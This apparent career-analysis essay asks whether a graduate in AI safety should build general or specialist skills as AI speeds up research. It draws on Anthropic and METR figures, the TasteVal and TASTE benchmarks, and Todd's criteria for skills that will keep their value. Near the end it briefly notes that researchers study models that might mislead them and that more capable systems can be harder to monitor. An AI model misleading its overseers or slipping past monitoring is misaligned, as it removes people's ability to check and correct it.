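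How much all this raises engineers' output depends on what else they do. A typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that other work can limit the gain. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and every piece of code still required as much of it, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. As an example of such code, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

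Two independent sources help put the companies' figures in context. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported early in 2026 that advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Globaia's summary, METR attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, mainly because AI helps researchers, and concludes that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

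Programming has therefore kept some of its value, but that value now comes more from knowing what to ask for and recognising a bad answer than from being able to write the code. Todd thinks it plausible that spending a month or two learning to code has become more valuable, while spending years on it may have become less so. The graduate could fit one or two months of programming into either job.

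### Research taste

Anthropic says people have an advantage in "research taste and judgment" for now. If that advantage lasted, research taste might be the ideal general skill, since every agenda needs people who can tell which experiments are worth running.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of this skill. The person or model taking the test describes an experiment in words, without writing any code. A separate AI agent runs the experiment on a single chip and reports the results, and the test-taker decides what to try next. The test ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The eight tasks are open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful prompts.

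Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had done research on closely related subjects, many of them recently at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid the experts to read up on the topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt.

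The main measure is how much computing the expert and the model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

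This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though that figure comes from less than a year of data. If the rate held for two more years, the length of the company job, the best model would be nearly 600 times as efficient as the experts and would match their 40-hour results in about four minutes. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, which would be a threefold improvement over two years. The models' speed at reaching good answers is improving much faster than their ability to find better answers than the experts.

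The test doesn't cover choosing a problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. Each task also comes with a quick and reliable score, whereas researchers often have to work out how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse too.

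Choosing what to measure matters a great deal in AI safety. For example, a model that was very good at making sparse autoencoders more accurate would only have helped Google DeepMind's interpretability team reach the same dead end sooner.

TasteVal also provides some evidence on original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final entries by originality, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' entries did either. About 72 per cent of the experts' entries combined published ideas, and 20 per cent followed an existing recipe. Originality may protect the best researchers from automation, but it would not have protected these experts on this test.

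*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose what to work on. It showed them pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. The 92 pairs are those on which researchers felt most confident, so they probably understate how much experts disagree. The test also rewards agreement with experts whether or not they are right. In 2024, for example, many experts would have preferred a proposal on sparse autoencoders to one on neurons.

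People's lead in judgement may not last. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone wrong and showed models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. The best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This shows improvement, but it does not show that the model has better judgement overall, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. The company suggests that AI could master research taste after being bad at it for a while, as happened with explaining jokes.

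AI has already done well on a safety problem for which people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic had a group of agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had taken about a week to close 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

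Research taste is also less general than it sounds. *Research is exploration* argues that people acquire it through experience of experiments in a particular domain, and that it loses value as the frontier moves. If so, an interpretability researcher's sense of which experiments will work would help only somewhat in AI control and hardly at all in policy. Skill at designing experiments did carry over when researchers moved between interpretability methods, but they were still working within the same field.

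What the graduate would do in the research post therefore matters more. If a supervisor chose the problem and the measure of success, and the graduate only planned experiments to improve the score, they would be practising the part of research that AI already does better than experts. They would gain longer-lasting skills by helping to choose the question and deciding whether the results answer it.

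### Todd's criteria

Programming and research taste both contain parts that AI does well and parts that it doesn't. Todd has proposed criteria for telling which skills will become more valuable. In the version he gave Qureshi in 2026, he looks for skills that are:

- hard for AI to automate, such as messy work that takes years to show results;
- complementary to AI, so that people with the skill are in greater demand as AI improves;
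- used to produce things that society would want much more of if they were cheaper, which economists call elastic demand;
- valued because a human does the work, as in caring for people.

In his 2025 article, he replaces the last criterion with "hard for others to learn" and treats the preference for a human as one reason work may be hard to automate. He looks for skills that meet at least two of the four criteria.

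Elastic demand explains why automating part of a job can increase employment. If AI does a share s of the work instantly, each person can handle 1/(1 − s) times as many cases. According to Todd, radiologists spend about a third of their time analysing images. If AI did all of that, each radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many patients, so demand would have to grow by half to keep them all employed. If AI did 90 per cent of the job, demand would have to grow tenfold, and if it did everything, no increase in demand would keep them employed.

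Bank tellers went through both stages. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch from 21 to 13, but branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. Then online banking replaced much of the rest of the job, and the total fell.

Demand for AI safety work is probably elastic too. METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff to do one or two a quarter, so finishing the current list would take four to eight years. If AI let each employee do twice as much, METR could get through the list faster and would still need as many people.

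"Hard to automate" is the least stable of the criteria. In June 2025, Todd wrote that AI could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour, and less than a year later Anthropic put the figure at 12 hours. People's preference for humans doesn't depend on what AI can do, but price can outweigh it. Todd notes that most couples use recorded music at their wedding, even though most would rather have a live musician.

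Applied to the skills that people in AI safety might build, the criteria give roughly these results:

| Skill | Hard to automate | Complementary to AI | Elastic demand | Valued because a human does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Mostly | Yes | Probably | Partly, because someone has to be responsible |
| Communication | Judgement and trust, but not routine writing | Partly | Unclear | Yes, if the audience trusts the person |
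| Political judgement | Yes | Partly | Limited by the number of posts | Yes |
| Programming | Less and less | Yes, for directing and reviewing | Yes | No |
| Narrow technical expertise | Only near the frontier | Yes, for checking AI's work | Depends on the field | Sometimes, for legal liability |

Management does best overall, which supports taking the company job. Todd expects organisations to have more managers overseeing small teams and large numbers of AI agents, and cites evidence that good managers of people are also better at managing AI. He also expects fewer of the entry-level jobs that used to lead to management, so an offer to manage people straight away is more valuable than it was. But if AI replaces junior staff, there will be fewer people to manage. A company where the graduate also directs AI agents would therefore be better preparation than one that works as it did in 2021.

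Communication involves several skills. AI can already draft routine reports, so writing a lot at the company is not much of a hedge if most of that writing is routine. AI is less able to decide what an official needs to know or to earn that official's trust. Todd still recommends practising writing because it helps people think.

Todd believes that citizens will want humans to make political decisions, and that knowing whom to talk to and how to present a proposal will stay valuable even if AI takes over the research briefs. Of the skills in the table, this is the safest from automation, but much of it is knowing particular officials, and some of those contacts lost their value each time influence moved between institutions. The graduate would also learn very little of it at an ordinary company.

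Narrow expertise is valuable as long as the expert knows more than AI does. Todd warns that this standard will keep rising and advises people to pursue expertise only if they can reach the forefront quickly and stay there. A research post with good supervision is one of the few ways for a beginner to do that.

These judgements suggest a problem for the idea of general skills, because a skill that is useful everywhere may often be one that AI will learn early. AI learns most easily from work that many people do on computers and write down. Data analysis and programming are useful almost everywhere partly because so many people do them in similar ways, which also gives AI plenty of examples to learn from. An official's reasons for distrusting a proposal, by contrast, are useful in one place and are rarely written down. Management is an exception, since it is both general and messy.

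Suppose the management, writing and data analysis skills learned in the company job would each have raised the graduate's later output by 10 per cent. If AI then removes the whole gain from data analysis and half the gain from writing, the total gain falls from 30 per cent to 15 per cent. That is enough to justify two years away only on Ord's forecast, whereas the full 30 per cent would have been enough on Erdil's as well.

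Todd's criteria are also mainly about what employers will pay for. One of his examples of complementary work is AI development, which he notes also increases the risks from AI. A skill can become better paid while doing nothing for safety, so the graduate should use the criteria to choose among skills that AI safety needs.

### Learning a new field with AI

AI may also make it easier to switch fields. Todd points out that people can now get cheap individual tutoring in almost any subject. Researchers at OpenAI now ask human specialists for less help. They post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments because so few people came. But these researchers were mostly getting help with their own company's systems, which is easier than moving from interpretability to policy.

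Faster learning would help people who specialise late as well as people who specialised in the wrong thing, so its effect on the graduate's choice is not obvious. The earlier career model, in which a beginner learns a specialism in one year and a specialist takes two to switch, can show the balance. The table gives the new thresholds for general training if AI halves both learning times and changes the lasting loss:

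| Time to learn a specialism | Lasting loss after switching | Threshold, 8 years | Threshold, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 40% | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Halved | 40% | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Halved | 50% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Halved | 10% | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Halving the time it takes to learn a new field makes almost no difference on its own to whether a graduate should specialise early. It matters much more how far people who switch remain behind those who were in the field all along, especially in a long career. If AI helps people who switch become nearly as good, a wrong early bet does little harm and the graduate should specialise. If it only helps them get started, the case for general training is about as strong as before.

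The size of the loss may depend on how well newcomers can check AI's work. Suppose 80 per cent of AI's results are right, and a specialist catches nine in ten of the wrong ones while a newcomer catches three in ten. If each missed error does three times as much harm as a right result does good, the specialist's work is worth 0.80 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.74 per result and the newcomer's 0.80 − 3 × 0.14 = 0.38, a loss of about 50 per cent. If 95 per cent of AI's results are right, the figures are 0.935 and 0.845, a loss of about 10 per cent. So better AI could make specialist knowledge less necessary, even if newcomers get no better at spotting mistakes.

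In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed for TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, so a newcomer who relied on it could easily mistake luck for progress. Experience does not always prevent confusion, though. One Anthropic employee wrote that when everything breaks, they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

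The remaining mistakes may be harder to find in AI safety than in other fields. Researchers study models that might mislead them, and OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. The example assumes that a newcomer catches the same share of errors however good AI becomes. If the remaining errors are mostly subtle, the newcomer will catch a smaller share, and the loss will shrink more slowly than in the example.

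Specialists have AI too, so the newcomer's disadvantage depends on which of them it helps more. TasteVal cannot settle this, because its experts worked on familiar subjects and designed their experiments without AI. Before choosing a job, the graduate could get some idea by spending a week or two on a small problem in a neighbouring field with AI's help, then asking a specialist to look for errors. If the specialist found only slips that the graduate could have caught with more care, switching later would probably be easy. If the specialist found that the whole approach was wrong and the graduate hadn't suspected it, AI would have sped up the work without making the graduate good at it.
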